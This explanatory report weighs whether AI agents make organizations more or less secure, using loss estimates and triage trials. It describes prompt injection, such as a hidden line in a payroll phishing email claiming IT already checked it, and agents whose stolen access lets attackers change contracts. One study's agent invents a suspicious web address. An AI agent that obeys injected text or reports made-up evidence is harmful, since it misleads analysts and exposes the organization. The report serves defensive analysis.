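# Does deploying AI agents inside an organization make it more or less secure overall?

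## AI agents at work, and how to compare security with and without them

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to take actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Organizations now use agents to investigate security alerts, answer customers, write code, sort email and approve purchases. These agents need access to the organization's systems, and attackers can steal or hijack that access. A single deployment can stop some attacks and enable others, so whether it makes the organization more or less secure overall depends on which effect is larger.

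Whether AI agents make an organization more or less secure depends on what they do and what they can access. An agent that only reads suspicious emails carries very different risks from one that can pay invoices, even if both run on the same language model. The overall effect is also hard to measure. An organization that uses agents can't observe what would have happened without them, and many published figures come from companies that sell agents or protection against them. The worst outcomes are so rare that most organizations have never experienced one. A rough estimate is still possible, but it has to start from the agent's tasks and access.

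### One agent and one reported email

Many larger organizations have a security operations center (SOC), a team that watches their systems for attacks and responds to them. Security software records events such as logins and network connections, and raises an alert when a pattern looks suspicious. *AI Security 2026* (2026), a report from the security software and monitoring vendor Sophos, describes a two-week window in which detection software narrowed 11.8 trillion events to 81,573 serious alerts, fewer than 50 per customer on average. Sophos estimates that only about one event in ten billion leads to a critical investigation. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flagged one harmless event in a thousand would raise about ten million false alarms for every real case.

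The alerts that remain after this filtering still need triage, the first decision about whether to close an alert or pass it on for investigation. Passing on a harmless alert wastes an analyst's time, but closing an alert about a real attack is much worse. The miss rate is the share of real attacks that are closed as harmless during triage.

Microsoft sells an agent that checks emails employees report as phishing (messages that impersonate a trusted sender to obtain a password or a payment). According to Microsoft's own figures in Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations*, 90% of reported emails are harmless, and an analyst can need up to 30 minutes to confirm that one is harmless. If a company's staff report 100 emails a day, checking the harmless ones could take up to 45 hours of analysts' time each day.

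Suppose an employee receives an email about a change to payroll details and reports it in Outlook. According to Microsoft's setup instructions, an alert policy in its Defender security suite picks up the report and creates an alert, which triggers the agent. The agent's language model receives the alert along with standing instructions on what to look for and how to answer. The model can only produce text, so it looks things up by writing requests to tools. Ordinary software carries out these requests and returns the results to the model. This agent's tools are plugins that connect it to Defender's data and to Microsoft's threat intelligence, which is information on known attackers and their methods.

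According to Microsoft, the agent then classifies the alert as malicious or a false alarm, explains its reasons in ordinary language, and resolves the false alarms itself. Unlike a chatbot that only offers an opinion, it can close an alert without asking anyone. Analysts can correct verdicts they disagree with, and the agent stores this feedback as its memory and uses it in later cases.

An AI agent needs a credential to work, meaning a password, key or token that proves identity to a system and carries permissions. Microsoft lets administrators create a dedicated identity for an agent and give it permission to read data from other security products. Under the long-standing rule of least privilege, a person or program gets only the access its task needs. An agent that sorts reported emails has to read them and update alerts, but it doesn't need to send mail or reset passwords. The rule also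 applies to the people who work with the agent. In Microsoft's list of roles, only a security administrator can set up, pause or remove the agent, or reject feedback that others have given it. That control over feedback matters because a false correction that stays in the agent's memory could lead it to close alerts about real attacks.

The access an agent needs also tends to grow. Microsoft now also offers triage of alerts about cloud systems and user accounts, including alerts about password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts. The agent must be able to read more data for each new type of alert.

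Attackers can also get in without a stolen credential by using prompt injection, which is text planted in material an agent reads that makes the agent follow the attacker's instructions. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. A phishing-detection agent is an obvious target because its job is to read messages that attackers wrote. The payroll email might contain a hidden line stating that the company's IT department has already checked the message. If the agent has only read access and is fooled, it misses an attack, but the damage could be much worse if it can also install software or send mail.

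The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written jointly by six agencies from five countries, gives a similar example, in which a phishing email gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The agencies list the same parts for agents in general (a model, tools, outside data, memory and planning steps) and warn that each widens the attack surface, the set of places where an attacker can try to get in. Measurements are needed to determine how often such attacks succeed.

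### Security agents, business agents and agents nobody approved

The phishing agent is a security agent, meaning one that an organization deploys to defend itself. Other security agents search for weaknesses before attackers find them. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists hardening systems and improving threat detection among the defensive uses of AI. Adoption is at an early stage, with 6% of security teams actively using agents and another 39% exploring them, according to a survey of security chiefs cited by Sophos.

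A business agent does any other work, such as coding, purchasing or customer support. The six agencies describe a hypothetical one that handles purchase approvals and correspondence with suppliers. For convenience, the organization gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges, which allow the attacker to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action in them.

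A security agent is meant to reduce losses from attacks, and it improves security overall if that reduction outweighs the exposure it adds. Most business agents also add exposure but have no direct security benefit. They may be well worth having for the work they do, but they improve security only if they replace something riskier.

Sometimes the greater risk is an AI tool that employees connected on their own. In April 2026 the web-hosting company Vercel disclosed a breach, meaning a confirmed exposure of data to someone not entitled to it. An employee had signed up for Context.ai, an outside AI productivity tool, with a corporate Google account and granted it every permission it requested. Attackers compromised Context.ai, reportedly after password-stealing malware infected a Context.ai employee's device, and took the access tokens that customers had granted. According to Sophos, they used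 these tokens to get into Vercel's internal systems. The attackers didn't need to trick a language model because the token already carried wide permissions, and Vercel's security team may never have assessed the company holding it.

Security staff call unapproved AI agents shadow AI. These agents are easy to leave out of an estimate because the organization never decided to deploy them and they aren't in any inventory. Yet they can have the same access as approved agents, with fewer people monitoring them.

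### Expected annual loss and the net effect

To compare an organization with and without agents, gains and exposures need a common unit. The usual choice is money per year. For each kind of harmful event, take the probability that it happens within a year, multiply by what it would cost, and add up the results:

expected annual loss = (p₁ × c₁) + (p₂ × c₂) + … + (pₙ × cₙ)

Here p is the yearly probability of an event and c is its cost, including recovery work, lost business, legal claims and fines. If an event can happen several times a year, the expected number of occurrences replaces the probability. The events must not overlap, so if a thief uses an agent's key to launch ransomware (malware that locks an organization's data until it pays), the loss goes into the sum only once.

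The baseline is what the organization's security would have been without the agents over the same period. Then:

net effect = expected annual loss with the agents − expected annual loss at the baseline

A negative figure means that the agents make the organization more secure.

A hypothetical company deploys an anti-phishing agent in its security operations center and an email assistant for its staff. The agents make two familiar kinds of loss less likely but introduce a new kind.

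| Event | Cost | Yearly probability, without → with agents | Expected loss, without → with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of an email account | $500,000 | 20% → 12% | $100,000 → $60,000 |
| Ransomware | $5,000,000 | 2% → 1.8% | $100,000 → $90,000 |
| Theft or hijacking of an agent's access | $3,000,000 | 0% → 1% | $0 → $30,000 |
| Total | | | $200,000 → $180,000 |

The net effect is −$20,000 a year, so the company is slightly more secure with the agents. That result depends on the 1% in the third row. If the true figure were 2%, that row would come to $60,000 and the total to $210,000, and the agents would make the company less secure. The break-even point is about 1.7%, and few organizations could say with any confidence whether their own figure is above or below it.

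The comparison should also include harm that no attacker causes. David Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has pointed out that defensive actions take place on live systems. His examples, reported by Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, were a patch that takes down remote access and a firewall rule that breaks a business function. He added that some board members would see little difference between such an outage and one caused by an attacker. An estimate that counts only attacks would miss these losses and so overstate the benefit of any security agent that can make changes to systems.

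The formula leaves out the value of the work that agents do. A company may reasonably accept a positive net effect, meaning slightly less security, in return for faster service or lower costs. It can make that decision better if it measures the loss of security separately from those benefits.

### Compared with what?

The table is based on the assumption that, without agents, the company would have carried on as before. This is the simplest baseline, but it is often unrealistic.

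The company could have spent the money for agents on something else. Suppose the same budget would have paid for another analyst and for physical security keys, which make stolen passwords far less useful, and that these would have cut the probability of an account takeover to 10% and of ransomware to 1.8%. There would also have been no agent access to steal. The expected loss would then be $140,000. With the agents it is still $180,000, so their net effect against this baseline is +$40,000.

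Business agents should be compared with ordinary software or a simpler process. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organizations to consider all the options for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value processes, which may carry less risk than using an agent. For example, a fixed script that copies invoice numbers from one system to another cannot be manipulated by a persuasive email. Vendors that compare their agents with an overworked human team will usually leave these options out.

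Now suppose the company would otherwise have banned AI tools, and some employees would have ignored the ban and connected private assistants to their work accounts, as the employee at Vercel did. If this added a 3% yearly chance of a $3 million loss, the baseline would rise by $90,000, to $290,000. The net effect of the approved agents would then be −$110,000. That figure optimistically assumes that employees give up their private tools once they have an approved one. If half of the risk from private tools remained, the improvement would shrink to $65,000.

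Sophos cites a survey by the identity-software vendor Saviynt and Cybersecurity Insiders in which 75% of respondents had discovered unapproved AI tools. Both Sophos and Saviynt sell products that address the problem, and discovering a tool doesn't mean it caused a loss. Still, the survey makes it hard to assume that an organization's staff used no AI during a year when it was formally banned.

Even for a single product, the baseline can vary from one customer to the next. Before administrators set up the phishing agent, Microsoft has them turn off a built-in rule that automatically resolves alerts about emails that users report. The agent replaces little or no human review at an organization that relied on this rule, but it replaces careful review at one where analysts read every report. With the same miss rate, it could therefore improve security at the first organization and weaken it at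 the second.

The sensible baseline is what the organization would actually have done otherwise, which the people deciding usually know. A company choosing between an agent and a new hire should compare those two. If a company has already failed to enforce a ban on agents, it should compare deployment with a ban that some employees ignore, not one that everyone obeys.

### Attackers' use of AI makes the baseline worse

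The words "over the same period" in the definition of the baseline are very important in late 2026 because attackers have agents too. An organization that deployed no agents would still face a different level of risk than it did a year earlier.

The rise in attacks came later than the warnings. Martin reported that by September 2026, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months with no comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, the head of the NCSC warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen a matching increase in exploitation. Three weeks later, the agency published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026), in which three officials reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

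Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, an article for the news site CyberScoop, reports that the officials had seen attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", software originally meant for testing an organization's own defenses. The attackers combined it with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agents tried to exploit everything a victim had exposed to the internet, in quick succession, and the damage ranged from outages to compromised systems. Johnson also quotes an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike on an attack against a healthcare organization in Argentina. The attacker told the model little more than to find a way in, and after 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send commands to a database.

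"A marked rise" is a judgement without a number, so nobody can put it straight into the formula. The direction is clear enough, though, and other evidence supports it. Sophos found an attacker running about a dozen agents that wrote malware and tested it against security products, cutting weeks of work to days. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on December 1 the NCSC called for organizations to reassess their risk after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built.

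Before-and-after comparisons are misleading when the baseline risk is rising. If account takeovers and ransomware become 50% more likely at the invented company the following year, with or without agents, the expected loss without agents rises from $200,000 to $300,000. With agents, those two losses come to $225,000. If attackers also look harder for keys and tokens, and the chance of losing an agent's access doubles to 2%, that adds $60,000, for a total of $285,000. A manager who sees losses rise from $200,000 to $285,000 after the agents arrived may well blame them. The correct comparison is with the $300,000 expected without agents in the same year, which shows that the agents still help a little.

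The example also shows that more attacks do not automatically strengthen the case for agents. The benefit fell from $20,000 to $15,000, although the attacks that the agents help against had become more common. An earlier NCSC assessment of the years to 2027 expected intrusion tools to reach more attackers and the growing use of AI in the country's systems to give them more to attack. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning in the November post that an attacker's agent can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Business agents add to this risk because each one needs keys, and some organizations will forget a few of them.

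The officials also wrote that none of the weaknesses was new and that good security practice can prevent nearly everything the NCSC has seen. This affects the choice of baseline because it strengthens the case for spending the money elsewhere. If an organization has old software open to the internet, patching it and tightening its logins may well prevent more loss than a triage agent would, without adding another identity to protect. The comparison is closer for an organization that has already done those things.

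The judgement covers only attacks up to November 2026, which were noisy and therefore easy to detect. Martin notes the agency's own warning that later frameworks may put more weight on stealth. The judgement also applies only where people follow good practice, and many organizations have left known weaknesses open for years, which is why the attacks worked. A fully patched network is the wrong baseline for an organization that would not have done the patching.

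For now, Chismon doubts that security agents will cancel out the attackers' gains. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal when an exploit works, and a failed attempt does the attacker almost no harm. Defensive work often has no clear sign of success, and a wrong action can cause the outage it was meant to prevent, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. In Martin's account, Chismon advises starting with low-risk uses, such as summaries of threat intelligence, and improving security by traditional means in the meantime. The NCSC is nevertheless building a system that will use agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks, so it evidently expects the balance to shift toward defenders.

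### Average loss and worst-case loss

Expected annual loss is an average, so it can be the same for very different risks. A company that loses $100,000 every year has the same expected loss as one with a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of losing $100 million, even though the first can budget for its loss and the second might not survive it.

Agents can move an organization from frequent small losses towards rare large ones. Suppose the invented company, in its first year, lets its security agent change the production systems that customers depend on. The agent now contains attacks faster, which cuts routine losses by another $60,000. But each year there is also a 1 in 2,000 chance that a hijacked or mistaken agent destroys those systems and their backups, at a cost of $100 million. That risk adds $50,000 to the expected loss, so the total falls from $180,000 to $170,000. By the formula, the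 wider access is an improvement, but if the company has $40 million in reserves, a $100 million loss would bankrupt it.

A company's own experience would be a poor guide to this risk, because it has a 99.5% chance of going ten years without the disaster, and its records would then contain only the savings. Among a thousand such companies, one would suffer the disaster about every two years. Several organizations may also suffer losses at once, because many rely on the same few suppliers. In the Salesloft/Drift incident, which Sophos also describes, attackers used access tokens from a single chatbot product to break into the Salesforce customer databases of multiple organizations.

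An estimate therefore needs to include both the average and the largest loss that could plausibly follow from an agent's access. Before deploying its own agents, Sophos asks what "the worst credible outcome" is, how far the damage could spread, whether anyone could reverse it and who is responsible. A read-only trial of a triage agent on isolated data passes this test easily, but an agent with write access to production systems does not, and Sophos advises organizations to reduce the risk or narrow the agent's scope before going ahead. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners are stricter, and advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Under that advice, the invented company would keep its agent away from production systems and give up $10,000 a year in expected savings.

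## Measuring what agents add to alert triage

The invented company guessed that its agents would cut the yearly chance of an email account takeover from 20% to 12%. Published trials measure how quickly and accurately analysts and agents sort alerts, but not how many attacks that would stop, so each organization has to work that out itself.

The miss rate matters most, but it has to be read together with three other measurements:

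- **Time per alert** is how long an analyst or agent takes to reach a decision.
- **False alarms** are harmless alerts that triage passes on as suspicious.
- **The escalation share** is the portion of all alerts that still reach a person.

An agent that immediately closes every alert would score well on triage time, false alarms and escalation rate, but it would miss every attack. If only 1% of alerts were real, it would also be 99% accurate.

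How useful an agent looks in a test also depends on how many of the alerts are real. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that investigate security incidents, an agent missed only 14 of 475 real attacks (2.9%) but raised false alarms on 85 of 319 harmless cases (27%). More than half of the cases were real, a much larger share than in a normal queue. At the same error rates, an agent given 10,000 alerts, 100 of them real, would catch 97 attacks and pass on about 2,640 harmless alerts. Analysts would have over 7,000 fewer alerts to review, but only one in 28 of those they received would be real.

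### Microsoft's trial of its phishing agent

Microsoft tested its phishing agent in a randomized trial, which Bono (2025) describes in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. Each of 167 professional analysts from outside the company sorted a queue of 25 emails. The 52 in the control group got the emails in random order, with no mention of AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email and a short explanation, with the emails it classified as malicious listed first. The remaining 59 got the same order without the verdicts and didn't know that an agent had arranged it.

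The emails were real, and Microsoft employees had reported them. Experts judged 11 malicious and 82 harmless. The agent classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to plant mistakes to test the analysts. He did this by reversing a verdict and using the explanation from a similar email. Each queue of 25 emails then had one harmless email marked malicious, one malicious email marked harmless, and 23 correct verdicts. On these queues the agent caught 80% of malicious emails, and 80% of its malicious verdicts were correct. Bono writes that this is close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples, so a customer at the time should have expected the agent to miss about one malicious email in five.

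In the trial, analysts worked through all 25 emails, including those that the product would have closed itself. Bono calculated the result as if they had reviewed only the flagged ones. On that basis, analysts with the agent would have found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, if the agent made no mistakes and 12% of emails in the queue were malicious. Under pessimistic assumptions, with the planted errors included and 20% of emails malicious, the figure was 3.1.

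Bono's calculation amounts to this:

gain = (precision × share of flagged attacks confirmed ÷ time per flagged email) ÷ (base rate × share of attacks found without the agent ÷ time per reported email)

Precision is the share of flagged emails that are malicious, and the base rate is the share of all reported emails that are malicious. If the agent made analysts neither faster nor more accurate on each email, the formula would reduce to precision divided by base rate. That ratio is about 8.5 for the perfect agent and 4 under the pessimistic assumptions, so analysts could gain this much just by opening fewer harmless emails. The measured gains are smaller partly because analysts who saw the verdicts spent 53% more time on each malicious email.

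The group that got the sorted queue without verdicts provides a direct check. In both scenarios, Bono attributes 83% of the gain to analysts skipping emails the agent judged harmless, and the other 17% to the verdicts and explanations. Most of the benefit therefore depends on whether a team can safely leave those emails unread.

The control group missed 21% of malicious emails, and analysts with a perfect agent missed 12%. When the agent flags only 80% of attacks, an attack goes unnoticed if either the agent or the analyst misses it. Analysts confirm 88% of the flagged attacks, so they find 70% of all attacks and miss 30%. Bono found no statistically significant difference from the control group and concludes that the faster work does not reduce protection. That conclusion is too strong for groups of about 50 people. After an adjustment for experience, the estimate was still four percentage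 points worse with the agent, more than the three points Bono had given as an example of an acceptable margin.

Whether the agent helps also depends on how many reports a team was reading before using it. The table below applies the trial's rates to 1,000 reported emails, 120 of them malicious, and uses the 80% agent.

| What the team reads | Emails opened | Attacks found | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
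| Every email, without the agent | 1,000 | 95 | 25 |
| Half of the emails, without the agent | 500 | 47 | 73 |
| Only the emails the agent flags | 120 | 84 | 36 |
| Every email, with the agent's verdicts shown | 1,000 | 97 | 23 |

On these figures, a team that reads fewer than about 89% of its reports would find more attacks by using the agent as Microsoft intends. A team that reads all of them would find fewer attacks with the agent, but it would open 880 fewer emails and could spend that time on other alerts. The trial didn't measure how analysts use the time they save.

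The rates are uncertain because they come from only 11 malicious emails, and a planted mistake may be easier or harder to spot than a real one. The analysts were outsiders who didn't know what ordinary mail at Microsoft looks like, and the control group wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless emails, so a company's own staff might do better without an agent. Pay depended on speed as well as accuracy, and finding a malicious email earned only four times as many points as recognizing a harmless one. A missed attack can do far more harm than a wrongly flagged newsletter, so the analysts may have hurried more than they would at work. Microsoft was also testing its own product. The paper's table of times mixes up its units, so only its percentages are usable.

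### Analysts rely too much on harmless verdicts

In the trial, the agent's wrong verdicts misled analysts much more when it cleared an attack than when it flagged a harmless email. Analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed 46% of the attacks it had wrongly cleared, while the control group missed 17% of the same attacks. When the agent wrongly flagged a harmless email, 54% of the analysts who saw the verdict got the email wrong, compared with 48% of the control group, a difference that could easily be chance.

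Bono sees this as another reason to let the agent close such emails, because analysts will usually agree with it anyway. But analysts still caught more than half of the agent's mistakes. In the table, reading the cleared emails cuts missed attacks from 36 to 23 but requires opening 880 more emails. It would take less work for analysts to check a random sample of closed emails without seeing the agent's verdict. They would catch few of the missed attacks, but the team could roughly estimate its own miss rate.

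Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated output too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a favorable view of AI. An analyst with a long queue is in much the same position, since disagreeing with a verdict that an alert is harmless means starting an investigation instead of closing the alert.

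A field study in a university SOC looks more reassuring. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built an agent that gathers evidence about an alert and drafts a report, while an analyst makes the decision. From late April through July 2026, six experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts they chose themselves. They reused some or all of the agent's text in 91% of cases but kept its verdict in only 67%. Once, the agent invented a suspicious web address, which the analyst discovered by asking where it came from. The researchers conclude that their observations ease concern about over-reliance.

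However, their evidence mostly concerns verdicts that required more work. The agent called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved a type of network tunnel that is normal at a university where students run their own devices. In all seven outright conflicts, the agent called the alert malicious and the analyst closed it as harmless. The published counts imply that analysts accepted all 38 of the agent's harmless verdicts. All 38 may have been correct, but nobody independently rechecked them, so the study can't show whether these analysts would have noticed an attack the agent had cleared.

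The same study shows why checking has to be quick. In the first four weeks, analysts used the agent on only three alerts because they didn't trust its written summaries of what other security tools had found. One insisted on repeating the searches by hand. The researchers then had the software attach screenshots of the original pages, and analysts used the agent on 105 alerts over the next two months. The three most frequent users seem to have saved 30% to 50% of their time, but that estimate relies on their memory of how long the work took before. One of them had estimated 8 minutes for a routine alert by hand, yet took a median of 20.6 minutes with the agent.

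### How often agents close alerts about real attacks

A phishing agent starts with the suspicious email. Many other alerts contain only a line or two from a log, so the agent has to decide what else to look up. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, built a benchmark called ALERT-BENCH to test this. They replayed four days of recorded network activity through the kind of software that SOCs use to collect and search logs. An agent received one alert at a time, searched the logs and decided whether to close or escalate it. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 were related to an attack.

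The researchers compared five common agent designs, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The simplest design ran up to three searches before answering, and it missed the fewest attack alerts, 91 (40.4%). A design that ran three investigations and took a majority vote missed 122. The worst design missed 158 (70.2%), although it checked its decision against a list of questions and processed more than six times as much text as the simplest design.

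Empty searches were a large part of the problem. One design closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, but only 30.3% when at least one search returned something. A search can come back empty because the agent looked at the wrong machine or the wrong hour, but the agents tended to treat an empty result as a sign that nothing had happened. In the design with the checking questions, asking the agent to review its own work corrected 25 wrong decisions but reversed 132 correct ones. The agents also searched about as much before closing an alert as before escalating it, even though people may never look at a closed alert again.

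Tsegai and colleagues then designed an agent to avoid these failures. It divides the work into separate roles:

1. A language model called the Strategist chooses what to search for. Ordinary software runs the searches and keeps a permanent record of the results. The Strategist has to treat an empty search as a gap in the evidence unless something else points to a harmless explanation.
2. The Strategist commits to a verdict and cites the records that support it.
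3. A model in the role of Adversary challenges the verdict. It has the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, so it is less likely to repeat the same mistake.
4. A Judge decides, or asks for another round of searches. To escalate an alert, it needs concrete evidence of an attack. To close one, it needs evidence of a harmless cause or a search complete enough to justify closing it.

This agent missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the five common designs. A perfect agent would have given analysts almost as many alerts to review, because 18.0% of all alerts were related to the attack. Only about 12 of this agent's 230 escalations were false alarms. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost 11 cents.

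The Adversary and the Judge contributed little to the lower miss rate. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, and each time it prevented a false alarm. It never reversed a decision by the Strategist to close an attack alert. In a smaller test with 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught the same share of attacks as the full design, 92.6%, while processing less than a fifth as much text. An organization that mainly wants fewer missed attacks may therefore gain more from better instructions for searching than from more models to check the answer.

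The attack in this test was also unusually easy to recognize. All but five of the 225 attack alerts came from an attacker scanning a website for hidden directories or for weaknesses in WordPress, the software that ran it. Such scanning is reconnaissance, which comes before a break-in and often leads to nothing. Only two alerts came from the attacker gaining higher privileges on a machine, and the redesigned agent missed one of them. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the attack alerts and no harmless ones. With hindsight, a simple script that escalated every alert from those two rules would have missed only five attack alerts, fewer than the redesigned agent.

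The researchers had also used 170 other alerts from the same network to adjust the new agent's instructions. They then tested it on a second recorded attack, which included password cracking and data theft, and it missed one of about 20 attack alerts. This result is encouraging, but 20 alerts are far too few to establish a miss rate of 5%.

An attack can still be detected after an agent misses one of its alerts. A single campaign produced all 225 attack alerts, and an analyst who received one of them might have uncovered the rest. If an intrusion triggers five alerts and an agent has an independent 40% chance of missing each one, it has only about a 1% chance of missing all five. But agents often make the same mistake on similar alerts, and all five common designs missed the same 26 alerts. A careful intruder may also trigger only one alert, or none. The expected-loss formula should use the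 chance of missing the whole intrusion, which is usually lower than the miss rate per alert, but we can't tell how much lower without knowing how the errors cluster.

GPT-4.1 is now old, and the choice of model makes a large difference. In the 300-alert test, the redesigned agent missed 7% of attack alerts with the small open model Qwen3.5 9B and 91% with Llama 3.1 8B, an older model of similar size. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) describes a broader benchmark in which 11 models answered questions about 25 security incidents. On average, GPT-4o correctly answered 58% of the questions about each incident, and the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 82%. Claude answered every question correctly for only 8 of the 25 incidents. Agents built on the models of late 2026 probably miss less than these figures suggest, but buyers need to know which model a product runs, since vendors have a reason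 to choose a cheap one.

### Results on alerts from a working SOC

Analysts in a SOC know which machines matter and which odd-looking programs are normal there. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) tried to give an agent the same knowledge. Two of the three work at the Chinese technology company Baidu, and their alerts came from a large company's SOC. For each of four alert types, their system uses 100 past alerts, with the analysts' decisions, to write and repeatedly revise a triage guide for the agent. It accepts a guide only if the agent misses none of the real threats among the 100. If no guide passes, people continue to do the triage.

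The researchers then tested each guide on 150 later alerts. The last column in the table follows from the accuracy they report.

| Alert type | Threats among 150 later alerts | Miss rate | Harmless alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 66 | 0% | 34% |
| Suspicious programs on a computer | 60 | 19% | 76% |
| Access to stored passwords | 19 | 0% | 47% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 0% | 98% |

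The 19% is a warning, because that guide had also missed nothing on the past alerts. A perfect record on only a few threats is weak evidence too. An agent that misses 45% of attacks would still have a 5% chance of catching five out of five, and one that misses about 15% would have the same chance of catching 19 out of 19. Only the phishing sample is large enough to make a miss rate above 5% unlikely.

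Where the agent had no misses, it sometimes saved much less work than expected. On alerts about stored passwords, it correctly judged 91% of the past alerts but only 54% of the later ones. Most of the later harmless alerts came from programs that were not in the earlier sample, including new security software, and the agent escalated many of these alerts. Escalating a harmless alert is safer than missing a real threat, but organizations install new software all the time, so somebody has to keep updating the guide.

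Chen and colleagues treated the analysts' decisions as the right answers, so a miss rate of zero means the agent closed nothing that the analysts had escalated. If the analysts had wrongly closed a real attack and the agent did the same, the test would count that as a success. Chen and colleagues also left out attackers who deliberately write alerts or emails to fool the agent, so these figures can't be applied to attackers who know an agent is doing the triage.

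### Faster investigations

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, randomly assigned 148 analysts to work on two alerts with or without an agent from Dropzone AI. Its *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that analysts with the agent finished 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate.

According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), 97% of analysts with the agent reached the right conclusion about an alert on publicly accessible cloud storage, compared with 68% of those without it. For an alert about failed logins, the figures were 85% and 63%. Participants were randomly assigned, so the agent probably caused these large differences. But they investigated only two alerts, both already escalated, so the benchmark doesn't measure miss or false-alarm rates in a normal queue.

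The association also presents the benchmark as evidence that the agent reduces fatigue. The completeness of investigations fell by 29% from the first alert to the second without the agent and by 16% with it. Two alerts provide very little evidence about fatigue over a whole shift, and the second may have been harder. Dropzone supports the project as a corporate member, though the association states that the company has no influence on the content.

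Microsoft had studied live operations before these experiments, using records from customers that adopted Security Copilot. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 adopters with 88 similar organizations. In the third month after adoption, the adopters resolved incidents about 30% faster than the comparison group, but there was no clear effect in the first two months. Organizations chose whether to adopt the tool, and some may have hired more analysts or bought other software at the same time, which could explain part of the difference. At the time, Security Copilot was mainly an assistant that summarized incidents and answered questions, so the results are only a rough guide to agents that close alerts themselves.

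*Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, examined whether quality had improved as well. Adopters were 68% less likely to have to reopen an incident in the third month, which suggests that analysts had made fewer mistakes. That figure excludes organizations that reopened more than 80% of their incidents. With them included, the reduction was 19% and no longer statistically significant.

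### Faster triage needs a faster response

In the 2024 study, timing started when an analyst opened an incident, so the 30% saving doesn't include the time an alert waited in the queue. An intruder has from the break-in until somebody locks the account or disconnects the machine, and triage is often a small part of that period.

Take an alert that waits in a queue for 90 minutes. An analyst then needs 30 minutes to confirm the attack, and an administrator locks the account four hours later. The intruder has had six hours. An agent that examines the alert immediately and takes one minute would cut this to just over four. If the intruder needs five hours to reach the customer database, the agent prevents the theft. If the intruder needs only three, the company loses the data either way, and with seven hours, it would have stopped the intruder without an agent. The saving in expected annual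 loss is therefore:

saving = intrusions per year × share in which the attacker's time falls between the new and old response times × cost of the loss prevented

None of the triage experiments measured the middle term, which changes as attackers get faster. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Google's *M-Trends 2026* found that the time between a first break-in and the handover to another attacker has fallen from eight hours to 22 seconds in three years. The new attacker still has to find something worth stealing or encrypting. But when they can start almost at once, more intrusions will be over before a four-hour response, however quickly an agent handles the alert.

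Google Cloud states that its triage agent has investigated more than five million alerts and cuts a typical 30-minute analysis to 60 seconds. It calls rapid remediation "the ultimate goal", but its automation that can help contain attacks is available only as a preview. An organization can speed up its response without such automation, for example by having someone on call at night with the authority to lock accounts. If it lets the agent lock accounts itself, a false alarm could cause the kind of outage that Chismon described, such as the finance team being locked out on the day it pays salaries.

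## Measuring what agents add to fixing weaknesses and investigating breaches

Besides helping to triage attacks that have already begun, agents can find and repair the software flaws that let attackers in and, after a breach, work out what the intruder did. In both cases the agent does part of the job, and security improves only if somebody finishes it.

### From finding a flaw to removing it

A flaw stops being a risk only when the corrected software is running on every affected machine. That takes six steps:

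1. **Discover:** someone notices a possible flaw in the code or in a running program.
2. **Confirm:** someone checks that the flaw is real and that an attacker could use it.
3. **Rank:** the organization decides how urgent it is compared with the other flaws awaiting repair.
4. **Patch:** a programmer writes the correction.
5. **Test:** someone checks that the patch closes the flaw and breaks nothing else.
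6. **Deploy:** administrators install it everywhere it is needed.

Agents can shorten most of these steps. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* describes a tool that reviews every code change as developers submit it. The tool flags a new feature that stores user input without checking it, and the developer corrects this before release, so no fix has to be deployed to customers later. AI can also help rank weaknesses by combining a flaw's severity with evidence that attackers are using it, or by identifying several minor weaknesses that together give an attacker a way in. These are scenarios, and the agency does not measure how often they work.

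When a company buys software, the vendor usually writes the patches, and the company only has to rank, test and deploy them. An agent that finds flaws in source code is therefore most useful to companies that write their own software.

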